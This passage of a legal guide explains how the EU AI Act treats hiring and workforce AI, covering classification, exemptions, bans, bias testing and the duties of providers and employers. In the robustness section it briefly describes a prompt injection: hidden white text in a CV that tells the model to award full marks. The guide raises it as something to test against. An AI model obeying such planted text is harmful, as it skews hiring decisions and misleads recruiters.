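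4. **It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.** A tool turns the attendance that staff have entered into a monthly report for managers, without flagging or scoring anyone.

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt, and the provider does not have to prove separately that the risk is low. But the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The writing assistant would lose its exemption if it turned a lukewarm report into an enthusiastic one. The attendance tool would presumably lose its exemption too if it listed the most absent workers first.

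Providers cannot gain an exemption by splitting a product into parts. If several components together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, and it does the same for AI agents that pass work to one another. A tool that only extracts data from CVs into a searchable database is exempt. The parsing stage of the software firm's ranking tool does nearly the same job, but its output is used in the ranking, so it is part of a high-risk system.

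### When a person makes the decision

Many employers have a person approve what the software suggests. The European Commission gives that approval little weight when classifying a system, because human review does not change the system's purpose. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence for an exemption, for example by showing that the system's own task is preparatory. A provider can't qualify for the exemption by adding an instruction that a person must approve every result.

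The exceptions depend on whether the system "materially influences" the decision. Under Recital 53, a system without such influence does not affect the substance of a decision, and therefore does not affect its outcome. The Commission applies this test by looking at how people use the output. For example, a background-check tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but an employer with many applicants may reject those labelled "high risk" before anyone opens their files. The ride-hailing company also has human oversight, but drivers who appeal rarely get their pay changed. Both systems are high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, also treats material influence as the key issue, even where a recruiter or manager remains formally responsible.

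A tool for evaluating candidates comes within point 4(a) if it "appreciably influences" the process, and a system that supports decisions on the terms of work comes within 4(b) if the person deciding "significantly relies" on it. The Commission sets no threshold for either. If the retailer's managers consult the recommended pay rises but depart from them a third of the time, it is hard to say whether they significantly rely on the system.

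The provider also has to answer the question before the first sale, when it cannot know how its customers will use the system. It can give instructions for using the output, but a recruiter with 400 applications to review in one afternoon may not follow them.

### How much of the exception survives for tools that score people?

The exemption covers almost no workplace systems, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets the exemption's conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. The European Commission names performance at work, reliability and behaviour among these aspects.

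The ranking tool meets all three parts. It is automated, a CV is personal data, and the score rates how well the applicant suits the job. Removing names from the CVs would not change this, since the retailer must be able to match each score to a person to invite anyone to an interview.

Even without the profiling rule, scoring tools would have trouble meeting the four conditions. The Commission considers that assigning a score or ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and that making a specific recommendation or evaluation goes beyond a preparatory one. In its examples, it usually refuses the exemption because the tool materially influences decisions, and it cites profiling only for the background-check tool. Profiling is the simpler ground for refusal, because a vendor that could show recruiters often ignored its scores would still have to explain why scoring applicants was not profiling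 them.

The rule also protects people other than applicants. The Commission describes a tool that detects departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. The tool could meet the third condition, but it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters conducting the interviews, so it profiles them and loses the exemption. A version that works on anonymised records of past decisions keeps the exemption.

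The status of filters that use plain facts is less clear. The Commission accepts that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgment. Dropping every applicant with less than five years' experience might not be profiling either, yet it can exclude hundreds of people. A filter that isn't profiling can still fall outside the exemption if it materially influences decisions. The Commission denies the exemption to the tool that searches professional networks using preset criteria such as years of experience, because its shortlist affects whom recruiters consider.

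The profiling rule treats a rough score that nobody looks at the same way as one that decides who gets an interview. A vendor whose tool produces the first kind of score could reasonably complain. But if the exemption depended on how far recruiters relied on a score, an authority would have to examine thousands of hiring decisions, which is much harder than checking whether a tool scores people.

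### Documenting and registering an exempt system

If a system is exempt, the high-risk duties do not apply to its provider or to the employers that use it. Article 6(4) still requires the provider to document its assessment that the system is not high-risk before selling it or putting it into service, and to register the system in an EU database. The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system is on the list, identify the exemption condition it meets and show that it does not profile anyone.

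The Digital Omnibus kept both duties but reduced the information that providers must register. In recital 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislature called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but wanted more proportionate requirements. Providers must still document their assessments, and national authorities should be able to request them.

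Nobody approves an exemption in advance. Market surveillance authorities can examine it later, order the provider to comply, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages employers to check the database before they buy. An entry would show the retailer that the provider claims an exemption, but not that any authority agrees.

The duties to document and register under Article 6(4) apply only to systems that match a use on the list, so a provider in doubt has a reason to conclude that its tool is off the list. The results can look odd. A provider has to register software that sends applicants a personalised acknowledgement, because the Commission places it on the list and then exempts it, but does not have to register a program that plans the working week of 3,000 people by availability, because that program is off the list.

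### The workplace bans

A system that falls under both Article 5 and Annex III is banned, and no safeguard can make it lawful. Two of Article 5's nine bans matter most at work.

The first prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace. Under the Act's definition, an emotion recognition system works from biometric data, which come from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of walking. The European Commission counts typing rhythm as biometric, but not the typed words. The ban would therefore cover software that inferred an employee's mood from typing rhythm. Software that inferred it from the wording of emails would fall outside the ban but could still be high-risk as a way of monitoring behaviour.

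Concluding that someone is happy because they are smiling is emotion recognition, but only detecting the smile is not. Calling the inferred emotion an "attitude" makes no difference. Pain and fatigue are physical states rather than emotions, so the ban does not cover a camera that watches a lorry driver for signs of sleep.

Whether voice analysis in a call centre is high-risk or banned depends on whose emotions the system infers. The Commission lists a system that detects angry customers from their tone and volume as high-risk, since customers are not at work. Article 5 would prohibit an employer from using the same system on its staff.

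The ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical and safety reasons. A system that qualifies is lawful but still high-risk, under the entry on biometrics in point 1(c) of Annex III rather than the one on employment. An employer cannot use the exception to collect data for appraisals. The Commission treats measurements of heart rate, fatigue or brain waves as potentially high-risk when an employer uses them to judge performance, even though they reveal no emotion.

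The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, as any physical or virtual space where people do tasks assigned by their employer or by an organisation they are affiliated with. This includes self-employed people and remote work. Video interviews are a less obvious case because candidates do not work for the company yet. But given this broad reading, a vendor whose tool scores candidates' enthusiasm from their faces should assume that the ban applies. Even if it did not, the tool would still be high-risk.

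The second ban applies everywhere, including at work. It prohibits biometric categorisation of individuals to deduce their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. For example, an employer may not use software that guesses from applicants' faces whether they are gay.

This ban is narrower than it may sound. Inferring ethnic origin or health from biometric data is high-risk rather than banned, though ethnic origin is hard to distinguish from race, which the ban covers. Inferring age or gender is not banned, and the entry on biometrics does not make it high-risk, but a tool that used the result to assess applicants would be high-risk as an employment system. The Commission does not regard clothes and accessories as biometric data, so the ban would not cover software that deduced an applicant's religion from a cross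 on a necklace. The applicant would have to rely on other law.

### Six tools

None of the six tools below infers emotions or sorts people by biometric data, so the bans do not apply. The results follow the Commission's draft.

| Tool | On the list? | Exempt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | Yes, 4(a) | No | High-risk |
| Interview scheduler | Yes, 4(a) | Yes, narrow procedural task | Exempt, with registration |
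| Job-advert writer | Yes, if it affects applicants' prospects | Only if a person sets the requirements | Exempt or high-risk |
| Shift planner using only availability | No | Does not arise | Not high-risk |
| Shift planner using past performance | Yes, 4(b) | No | High-risk |
| General chatbot that a recruiter asks to rank candidates | Depends on how the provider presents it | No | High-risk or unsettled |

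**The CV ranker** is the clearest high-risk case. The European Commission describes a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, lists (such as "top 5 candidates") or labels (such as "high fit"). Recruiters can overrule it, but its output is a primary input to their decision. The software firm's tool closely fits this description and also profiles applicants.

**The interview scheduler** matches candidates' free times with recruiters' calendars and sends reminders. It can also record that a candidate needs a sign language interpreter. That record is sensitive personal data, but the scheduler does not evaluate anyone, so it is not profiling. It could lose its exemption if the vendor added a feature that offered the earliest slots to the highest-ranked candidates or predicted who would miss their interview. Predicting missed interviews would be profiling because it is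 a prediction about a person's reliability.

**The job-advert writer** processes no applicants' data, so the profiling rule does not apply and its classification depends on how much it influences hiring. The tool is exempt if a recruiter specifies the tasks, qualifications and skills, and it only turns them into text. If it works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job, the Commission considers it high-risk, because those requirements strongly affect who can succeed and may reproduce bias from past hiring.

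In practice this line is easy to cross. A recruiter might type "shop manager, full time" into a tool built on a language model and get back an advertisement asking for five years of unbroken retail experience. Nobody at the retailer chose that requirement, and it would put off people who had taken time out to raise children. A vendor that wants the exemption probably has to stop its model from adding requirements, and telling the recruiter to check the text would not be enough.

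**A shift planner that uses only workers' availability** may not be an AI system if it merely applies fixed rules. Even if it is one, the Commission treats the hours workers enter as a neutral criterion, so the planner does not allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Faegre Drinker's warning that shift-scheduling algorithms are presumptively high-risk is therefore too broad for this kind of planner.

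Working hours are among the terms of a job, however, and the Commission counts a significant change to someone's regular hours as a decision about those terms. A planner that cut a cashier from 30 hours a week to 15 might therefore come within point 4(b), even if its only data about the cashier was availability. The draft does not discuss this overlap. The safest design would keep each worker's total hours fixed and let the software set only their timing.

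A shift planner that uses past performance matches several parts of point 4(b). The Commission's example ranks workers by punctuality, customer ratings and refused shifts. It evaluates them, allocates their work accordingly and affects their pay. The system would still be high-risk if a manager approved the rota each Friday. A retailer could avoid the classification by removing the individual data, for instance by using sales figures for the whole shop to predict how many cashiers it needs and then assigning people by availability.

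**The general chatbot** is the hardest case. If one of the retailer's recruiters pastes 40 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten, the chatbot does the same job as the CV ranker and profiles the applicants in the process. But its classification depends on the use its provider intended. If the provider advertises it for comparing candidates, it is a high-risk system and the provider has the corresponding duties. The European Commission interprets the Act as treating the chatbot the same way if the provider markets it for every kind of task and does not consistently exclude recruitment.

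That would make many general chatbots high-risk unless their providers excluded every use listed in Annex III, not only hiring. Most providers would surely rather write those exclusions into all their materials than put a general assistant through a conformity assessment. If they do, the chatbot itself is not high-risk, but the retailer may take on a provider's obligations. Under Article 25, this happens when a company changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

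A company policy of ranking all applicants with the chatbot looks like such a change. A single request from one recruiter is a much less clear case, especially if the retailer has forbidden such requests. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

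## What must the maker of a high-risk employment system do?

From 2 December 2027, the software firm may not sell a new CV ranker in the EU until it has built the tool to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, checked that it meets them, signed a declaration that it does and registered the tool. The firm has further duties while customers use it. The Act applies the same requirements to every high-risk system, from exam software to border control, so much of the firm's work is deciding what they mean for a program that ranks people.

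Suppose the tool sends each CV to the licensed language model with a fixed instruction to score it from 0 to 100, and the firm has not trained or adjusted the model. Punzi and colleagues considered this set-up the hardest case for a provider, so they used it when they designed their recruitment checklist with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They split the articles into single requirements, attached between one and 22 questions to each, and gave examples of evidence that would answer them. The checklist is far more concrete than the Act, but it has no legal force, the researchers have not yet tested it in user studies, and no applicants helped design it.

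### Managing risk

Article 9 requires the firm to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the tool's life. It must consider normal use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and whatever it learns after the sale. One foreseeable misuse of the ranker would be to reject everyone who scores below 60, when the firm designed the score only to rank CVs.

The article also sets an order for dealing with risks. The firm must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for any remaining risk, inform the employer and, where appropriate, train the employer's staff. If the model marks down people with gaps in their work history, for example, the firm could remove the dates from each CV and give the model only the total years of experience. If that works, the firm may not rely on a warning about career breaks in the manual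 instead.

The firm must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a word the Act does not define. Its evidence would be test reports and a register that records how likely and how serious each risk is, what the firm did about it and who accepted the remaining risk. For the scoring function, Punzi and colleagues suggest comparing scores across demographic and language groups and running the same prompt on varied applicant profiles. Article 9 also requires the firm to consider people under 18, which matters if the retailer hires sixteen-year-olds for Saturday shifts.

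Before selling the tool, the maker must test it against measures and thresholds it set in advance. It can test with old or invented CVs, or on real applicants under Article 60. Testing on real applicants requires a market surveillance authority's approval and the applicants' informed consent. It may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to another six.

### Data

Under Article 10, the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the system. If the developer does not train a model, only the test data must meet these standards.

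Punzi and colleagues apply this lighter rule to a licensed model that the provider uses unchanged. They are probably right, since the provider could not vouch for training data it never saw, but the Act does not clearly address models trained by another company. The lighter rule also leaves the data that most shaped the scores outside Article 10. Suppliers of general-purpose models have to document their training data, but the Act does not require those data to be representative of job applicants.

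Much therefore depends on the test set. CVs from English-speaking software engineers would be unsuitable for testing a tool that ranks shop managers in Lyon. According to the checklist, the firm should know whether its tool treats similar qualifications from different countries as equal, and whether postcodes or gaps in employment stand in for protected characteristics. It should also know how the tool handles applicants who describe themselves modestly or who wrote their CVs with a chatbot.

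Someone also has to decide which of the test applicants are qualified. If the firm treats recruiters' past decisions as correct, it tests whether the tool agrees with those recruiters, including where they were wrong.

### A worked bias test

Article 10 requires the firm to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against any it finds. Suppose the firm runs the ranker on the records of 1,000 people who applied to manage shops, 600 men and 400 women, and counts who would reach the shortlist. Experienced recruiters who have not seen the scores judge which applicants were qualified.

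| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Shortlisted | 120 (20%) | 56 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Qualified | 180 (30%) | 100 (25%) | 0.83 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 108 (60% of qualified) | 50 (50% of qualified) | 0.83 |

People who test hiring tools often compare such ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ranker fails this test with a ratio of 0.70 for all applicants, but would pass with 0.83 if the firm counted only qualified ones.

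The results differ because the men and women who applied were not equally likely to be qualified. For each sex, the shortlisting rate is

*rate* = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

where *q* is the share of applicants who are qualified, *t* is the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist, and *f* is the share of unqualified applicants who do. For men this gives 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.029, or about 0.20. For women it gives 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.14.

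The overall ratio therefore combines two gaps. A smaller share of the women were qualified, and the tool picked a smaller share of the qualified women than of the qualified men. Each gap alone gives a ratio of 0.83, and multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.69. The few unqualified people on the shortlist raise the overall ratio to 0.70.

If the tool had treated equally qualified men and women alike, the overall ratio would still have been only 0.86, so a ratio below 1 does not prove that the tool is at fault. But the 0.83 among qualified applicants does not show that the tool is fair, even though it is above 0.8. At the men's rate, ten more qualified women would have reached the shortlist, 60 instead of 50.

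The retailer could not discover any of this from the shortlist, where 90% of the men and 89% of the women are qualified. A recruiter would see a good and apparently even-handed list.

Chance could also produce either gap. If the tool shortlisted men and women at equal rates, a gap as large as the one among all applicants would occur about 1.5% of the time. For the gap among qualified applicants, the figure is about 11%, because that comparison involves only 280 people. The firm therefore has stronger statistical evidence for the gap among all applicants, which is less informative about the tool.

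The comparison among qualified applicants also depends on the recruiters' judgment of who was qualified. Suppose they wrongly rated 20 women as unqualified because of career breaks, and the tool shortlisted none of them. When the firm corrects the error, it finds that the tool shortlisted 50 of 120 qualified women, or 42%, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

The Act does not specify which measure to use or set a minimum ratio. Article 9 leaves the firm to choose thresholds that suit the tool's purpose, but the firm must choose them before testing, which should stop it from picking whichever ratio looks better. A careful firm would report both ratios. The overall rate is harder to manipulate because it requires no judgment about who is qualified, but the rate among qualified applicants is closer to what a fair ranker should equalise.

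### Using sensitive data to find bias

The firm could run this test because it knew the applicants' sex, which EU data protection law does not class as specially protected. Companies generally may not process data in the law's "special categories", which include ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership. A firm that strictly follows this rule may never find out whether its tool disadvantages Roma applicants, for example.

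Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council inserted through the Digital Omnibus, makes an exception. It replaces and widens Article 10(5) of the original Act. The provider of a high-risk system may use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
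2. The firm applies technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations can see the data, and the firm documents their access.
4. The firm does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
5. The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
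6. The firm's data protection records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

The firm has to rule out alternatives before it uses real data, so it should probably start with invented CVs that differ only in the name, as researchers do in their audits. Those tests show how the model reacts to a name, but they miss other differences between real applicants, such as a foreign diploma or a first job in a family shop. This limitation is the firm's best argument for using real data.

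The ban on sharing sensitive data is awkward when a tool runs on another company's model. The firm can keep the ethnicity labels on its own computers, send out only the CVs and match the scores to the labels when they come back. But some CVs themselves contain sensitive data, such as a mention of a church or a union post. Read literally, the ban would also keep the data from an independent auditor. Punzi and colleagues list auditors and cloud providers among the outsiders who must not receive it.

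Article 10(5) covered only providers, but Article 4a also covers employers. The retailer holds the real applications, so it may be better placed to run the test, and it could then give the firm only the totals. Article 4a does not require the retailer to do this. The firm's own duty to look for bias comes from Article 10 and starts in December 2027, but the legislature made the exception available immediately so that providers could prepare.

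### Documentation, logs and instructions

Article 11 requires the firm to write technical documentation before it sells the tool and to keep that documentation up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the tool's purpose and version, how it works and what it optimises for, the main design choices, the test data, and the signed and dated test reports. For the ranker, that should include the exact instruction sent to the model, the model's name and version, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs. Without these details, nobody could later work out why the same applicant scored 71 on Monday and 64 on Tuesday. The firm must keep the documentation for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

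Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically. The Act states what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the tool works in use, but does not list what an employment system must log. A useful log would include the job description, the prompt, the model version, the score and whether the recruiter departed from the ranking. The maker could then notice if applicants with Polish-language CVs suddenly scored ten points lower. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, though a rejected applicant could easily take longer than that to complain.

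Article 13 requires the maker to give the employer instructions for use. These must cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, the input it needs and how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, they must also include how the tool performs for particular groups. The retailer should therefore learn of the 0.70 and the 0.83 before it uses the tool to rank anyone. The instructions should also explain what the score means, because a recruiter may well read 80 out of 100 as an 80% chance that the candidate will do the job well.

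### Designing for human oversight

Article 14 requires the firm to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. A recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the tool. The design must also help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The firm can build these oversight measures into the tool or specify them for the employer to carry out.

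An override button does nothing for the 380 applicants whose CVs the recruiter never opens. A better design might add a random sample of low-ranked CVs to every shortlist without marking which they are. The recruiter would then judge some of those applicants without knowing they had been ranked low, and the firm would learn how often the ranking was wrong.

Explanations are harder to provide. The firm could have the language model explain each score, but in Karvonen and Marks's audit the models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias in their decisions. The firm would get a more reliable explanation by changing one item in the CV, such as a qualification, and measuring how much the score changes. This costs more because it takes extra requests to the model.

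Checking that oversight works is harder still. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts ways of verifying compliance into controls, which establish that a procedure or feature exists, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over, while five of its seven methods for technical robustness are tests.

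A firm that relied only on such controls could show that recruiters are able to correct the ranking, but it would not know whether they ever do. Punzi and colleagues also ask for evidence that measures against over-reliance work, such as usability studies and comparative trials. The firm could place 20 strong CVs near the bottom of a trial ranking and count how many the recruiters move up. If they move up only two, the tool does not have effective oversight, even though recruiters are able to correct its ranking.

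### Accuracy, robustness and security

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the firm must declare in the instructions. Accuracy has no obvious meaning for a tool that ranks candidates. The firm could measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, or how well the people it ranked highly went on to do in the job. Only the employer has data on job performance, and only for the people it hired, so most firms will presumably measure agreement with recruiters.

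Robustness is easier to test. The firm can submit the same CV in two layouts, or twice on the same day, and compare the scores. Buscemi and colleagues also list stress tests, checks for drift in the data and deliberate attacks. For failures that start with the model's supplier, such as an outage or an unannounced update, Punzi and colleagues suggest version control, a fallback and monitoring for unusual output. The firm could monitor output with little effort by rescoring the same 500 test CVs every week.

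The tool must also resist manipulation. An applicant could add white text on a white background that tells the model to give the CV full marks. A recruiter would not see the text, but the model would read it. As evidence, the firm would provide a report of such attacks and how many succeeded.

### Quality management and the missing standards

Article 17 requires the maker to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, risk, suppliers, incidents and dealings with authorities, and to make named staff responsible for them. The evidence of compliance is the policies and records showing that staff follow them.

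This is also the only area with a harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. EVS, Estonia's standards body, considers it especially useful for showing compliance with Article 17.

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a firm that does so is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. An authority then needs a reason to conclude that the firm falls short of them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it. If the standards bodies do not deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption.

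The ranker's hardest problems fall under Articles 9 to 15, for which the firm still has no cited standard to follow. EN 18286 can require the firm to have a procedure for testing bias, but it can't specify which ratio to calculate. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard is not specific to any sector. The later standards may not give a figure for hiring either, since they must also cover credit scoring and exam marking. How the standards bodies work is also in dispute. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for more openness.

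### The provider assesses itself

Under Article 43, the provider of an employment system carries out the conformity assessment itself, following the internal control procedure in Annex VI. No outside body has to examine the system before the provider sells it. In recital 43 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council note that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems whose assessment can involve an outside body.

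The firm goes through the following steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15.
3. It verifies that the way it actually designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, and so takes responsibility for the tool's compliance.
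5. It affixes the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the tool only digitally.
6. It registers itself and the tool in the EU database.

The database entry is public and includes the declaration and the instructions for use, so an applicant who knew the tool's name could read what the firm had told employers about it. The full technical documentation stays with the firm unless an authority requests it.

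Self-assessment relies heavily on the firm's honesty. In the bias test, the firm chose the applicants, the recruiters who judged them, the measure and the threshold, and then assessed the result itself. An outside assessor would have more reason to question those choices. But with no agreed standard for bias in hiring, the assessor would have little to check them against, and might certify only that the paperwork was complete. The Commission can extend outside assessment to employment systems by delegated act, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough qualified assessors exist.

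The firm must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's text of the Act defines this as a change that the firm did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. The definition seems to let the firm plan ahead for new versions of the language model. The firm could commit in the documentation to switching only if the new version's results on the test set stay within stated limits. Without such a plan, a supplier's routine update could require a new assessment.

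### After the sale

Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs in use, following a written plan. The Omnibus dropped the Commission's power to impose a binding template for this plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start.

The plan for the ranker might be to repeat the bias test every quarter on each customer's results. The firm will need its customers' help, because it does not know whom they interviewed or hired. If the firm finds that the tool does not comply, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool and inform the employers that use it.

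The firm must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. Under the AI Act, these include any breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, if the system led to it directly or indirectly, whereas in product safety the term usually means deaths and injuries. Unlawful discrimination by a ranker should therefore qualify. The general deadline is 15 days after the firm becomes aware of the incident, but two days for a "widespread infringement", which a biased tool used by customers in several countries might well cause.

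Few firms seem likely to report themselves on this ground. A death is obvious, but whether a ratio of 0.70 amounts to unlawful discrimination is a legal question, and the firm's own lawyers will probably advise caution. Firms that monitor more closely will also find more incidents to report.

### What the firm cannot learn about its language model

According to Punzi and colleagues, the software firm is entitled to only limited information about the model it licenses. The model's supplier must prepare detailed technical documentation, including the training process and the reasons for the main design choices, but only the authorities receive it. The firm gets a shorter description under Annex XII, with general information about the model, its development and where its data came from. Trade secret protection can further limit what the firm receives.

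The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a standard documentation form. Punzi and colleagues conclude that it does not close the gap, because the Code is voluntary and the form largely keeps to the same division. The firm may never learn whether the training data included CVs, how the supplier tried to remove bias from the model, or why a new version scores people differently.

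How much this matters depends on the duty. The bias test needs only CVs and scores. Punzi and colleagues give one sample question for each of Articles 9 to 15, and for each question they list some evidence a firm could gather about a closed model. For example, the firm could remove parts of a CV and record how the score changes. The gap is more serious for Annex IV, which requires the firm to describe the system's logic and the relevance of its parameters. The gap also makes changes hard to manage, because test results may not hold after the model is updated.

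Article 25(4) is supposed to fill the gap with a contract. In the version the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, the firm and its supplier must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the firm needs "to fully comply" with the Act. The new wording expressly covers suppliers of AI models, and a breach can now lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

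On paper, this entitles the firm to more than Annex XII does, because it covers what the firm needs rather than a fixed list. But a software firm with 30 staff will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The supplier could argue that those terms already specify what is necessary, and recital 88 of the Act allows it to protect its trade secrets. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, may recommend model terms, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. They suggest starting from the EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI.

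A useful agreement would at least give the firm advance notice of changes, access to the old version while it retests, and the results of the supplier's own bias tests. None of these requires the supplier to reveal how it trained the model, so trade secrets would be a weak excuse for refusing them.

The firm could instead use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It could keep the same version as long as it liked and examine the model's internals, which Karvonen and Marks's method of removing bias requires. Punzi and colleagues note that closed models still tend to perform better and even an open one is hard to interpret. It is also unclear how the firm would get a written agreement from a supplier that has only posted its model online.

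An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV ranker becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Article 25(2) normally requires the chatbot's original provider to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Chatbot makers already have good reason to exclude such uses, so the employer could have no right to this help.

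### Smaller firms

The Act makes some allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff. The Omnibus extended several of these allowances to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff. Companies must also fall within financial limits to qualify for either category.

| Allowance | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| A simplified form for the technical documentation, which the Commission must draw up | Small and medium-sized firms, small mid-caps |
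| Quality management in proportion to the firm's size | All providers, smaller ones in particular |
| Simplified compliance with parts of the quality management system | Small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies |
| Fines capped at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover | Small and medium-sized firms, small mid-caps |

Before the Omnibus, only microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff) could use the simplified approach to quality management. Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other states. A firm can use the sandbox to develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it.

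These allowances reduce paperwork and penalties but don't change the requirements for the tool. A vendor with ten staff still has to test its ranker for bias. It also needs the same information about the language model as a multinational does, but has much less power to get it from the supplier.

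## What must an employer that uses such a system do?

When the retailer buys the ranking tool, it receives instructions for use and takes on duties, most of which are in Article 26, which applies from 2 December 2027. The retailer must use the tool as intended, monitor it and tell people about it. These duties are much lighter than the software firm's, and the retailer does not have to prove that the tool complies with the Act. The duties do not apply if the retailer keeps using an exempt older version.

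Article 26 is short and leaves many details unspecified. The Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on the duties of providers and deployers, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It does not appear to have published them yet, so employers have little guidance beyond the wording of the Act.

### From the instructions to the logs

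The retailer must first take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the instructions. If the instructions limit the score to ranking, a recruiter who rejects everyone below 60 puts the retailer in breach. So does a manager who uses the tool to decide which existing staff to make redundant, if the firm built it only for job applicants. This duty gives legal force to a private company's manual, and a vague manual requires less of the retailer than a detailed one.

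The retailer must then assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 does not set the number of people, the amount of training or the time required. The employer may organise its own staff as it chooses, as long as it carries out the oversight measures that the provider specified.

The duty on input data covers only what the retailer controls. The retailer does not choose who applies, but it writes the job description, sets the criteria and uploads the files. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the tool's purpose. That standard is hard to apply to a single CV, so the sensible reading is that the retailer should give the tool the kind of material the firm tested it on. If the firm tested it on French and German text files, the retailer should not upload scans of Portuguese CVs. If a scheduler uses performance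 data, a faulty scanner at one till could make every cashier who works there look slow.

The retailer must also monitor the tool as its instructions direct. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk, it must tell the market surveillance authority and either the firm or its distributor without undue delay, and stop using the tool. "Risk" here is a term from EU product-safety law that means potential harm, including to fundamental rights, beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

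Suppose the personnel manager notices that the tool has shortlisted none of the 45 applicants over 55 in the last three rounds. Recruiters reread their CVs and consider nine of the applicants well qualified. That is surely a reason to suspend the tool, even though nobody has proved unlawful discrimination. The retailer therefore needs a plan for reading 400 CVs without it.

If the retailer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the firm, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. A breach of equality law can be a serious incident, so the retailer might have to report something that rejected applicants could sue it for. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission has issued draft guidance and a reporting template for serious incidents.

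Finally, the retailer must keep any of the tool's logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the software firm hosts the tool on its own servers, the firm may hold all the logs, so the retailer should make sure its contract gives it access. Without access, it could not work out later why the tool ranked someone 143rd.

Article 26 adds a few duties that matter less to a shop chain. Employers must use the provider's information when they do a data protection impact assessment and must cooperate with the authorities. An employer that is a public authority must also register its use of a high-risk system and may not use one that is missing from the EU database.

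### Telling people about the machine

The Act contains several easily confused duties to inform people. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, while Article 26(11) requires that they be told when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. A candidate may be entitled to one of these notices without the other.

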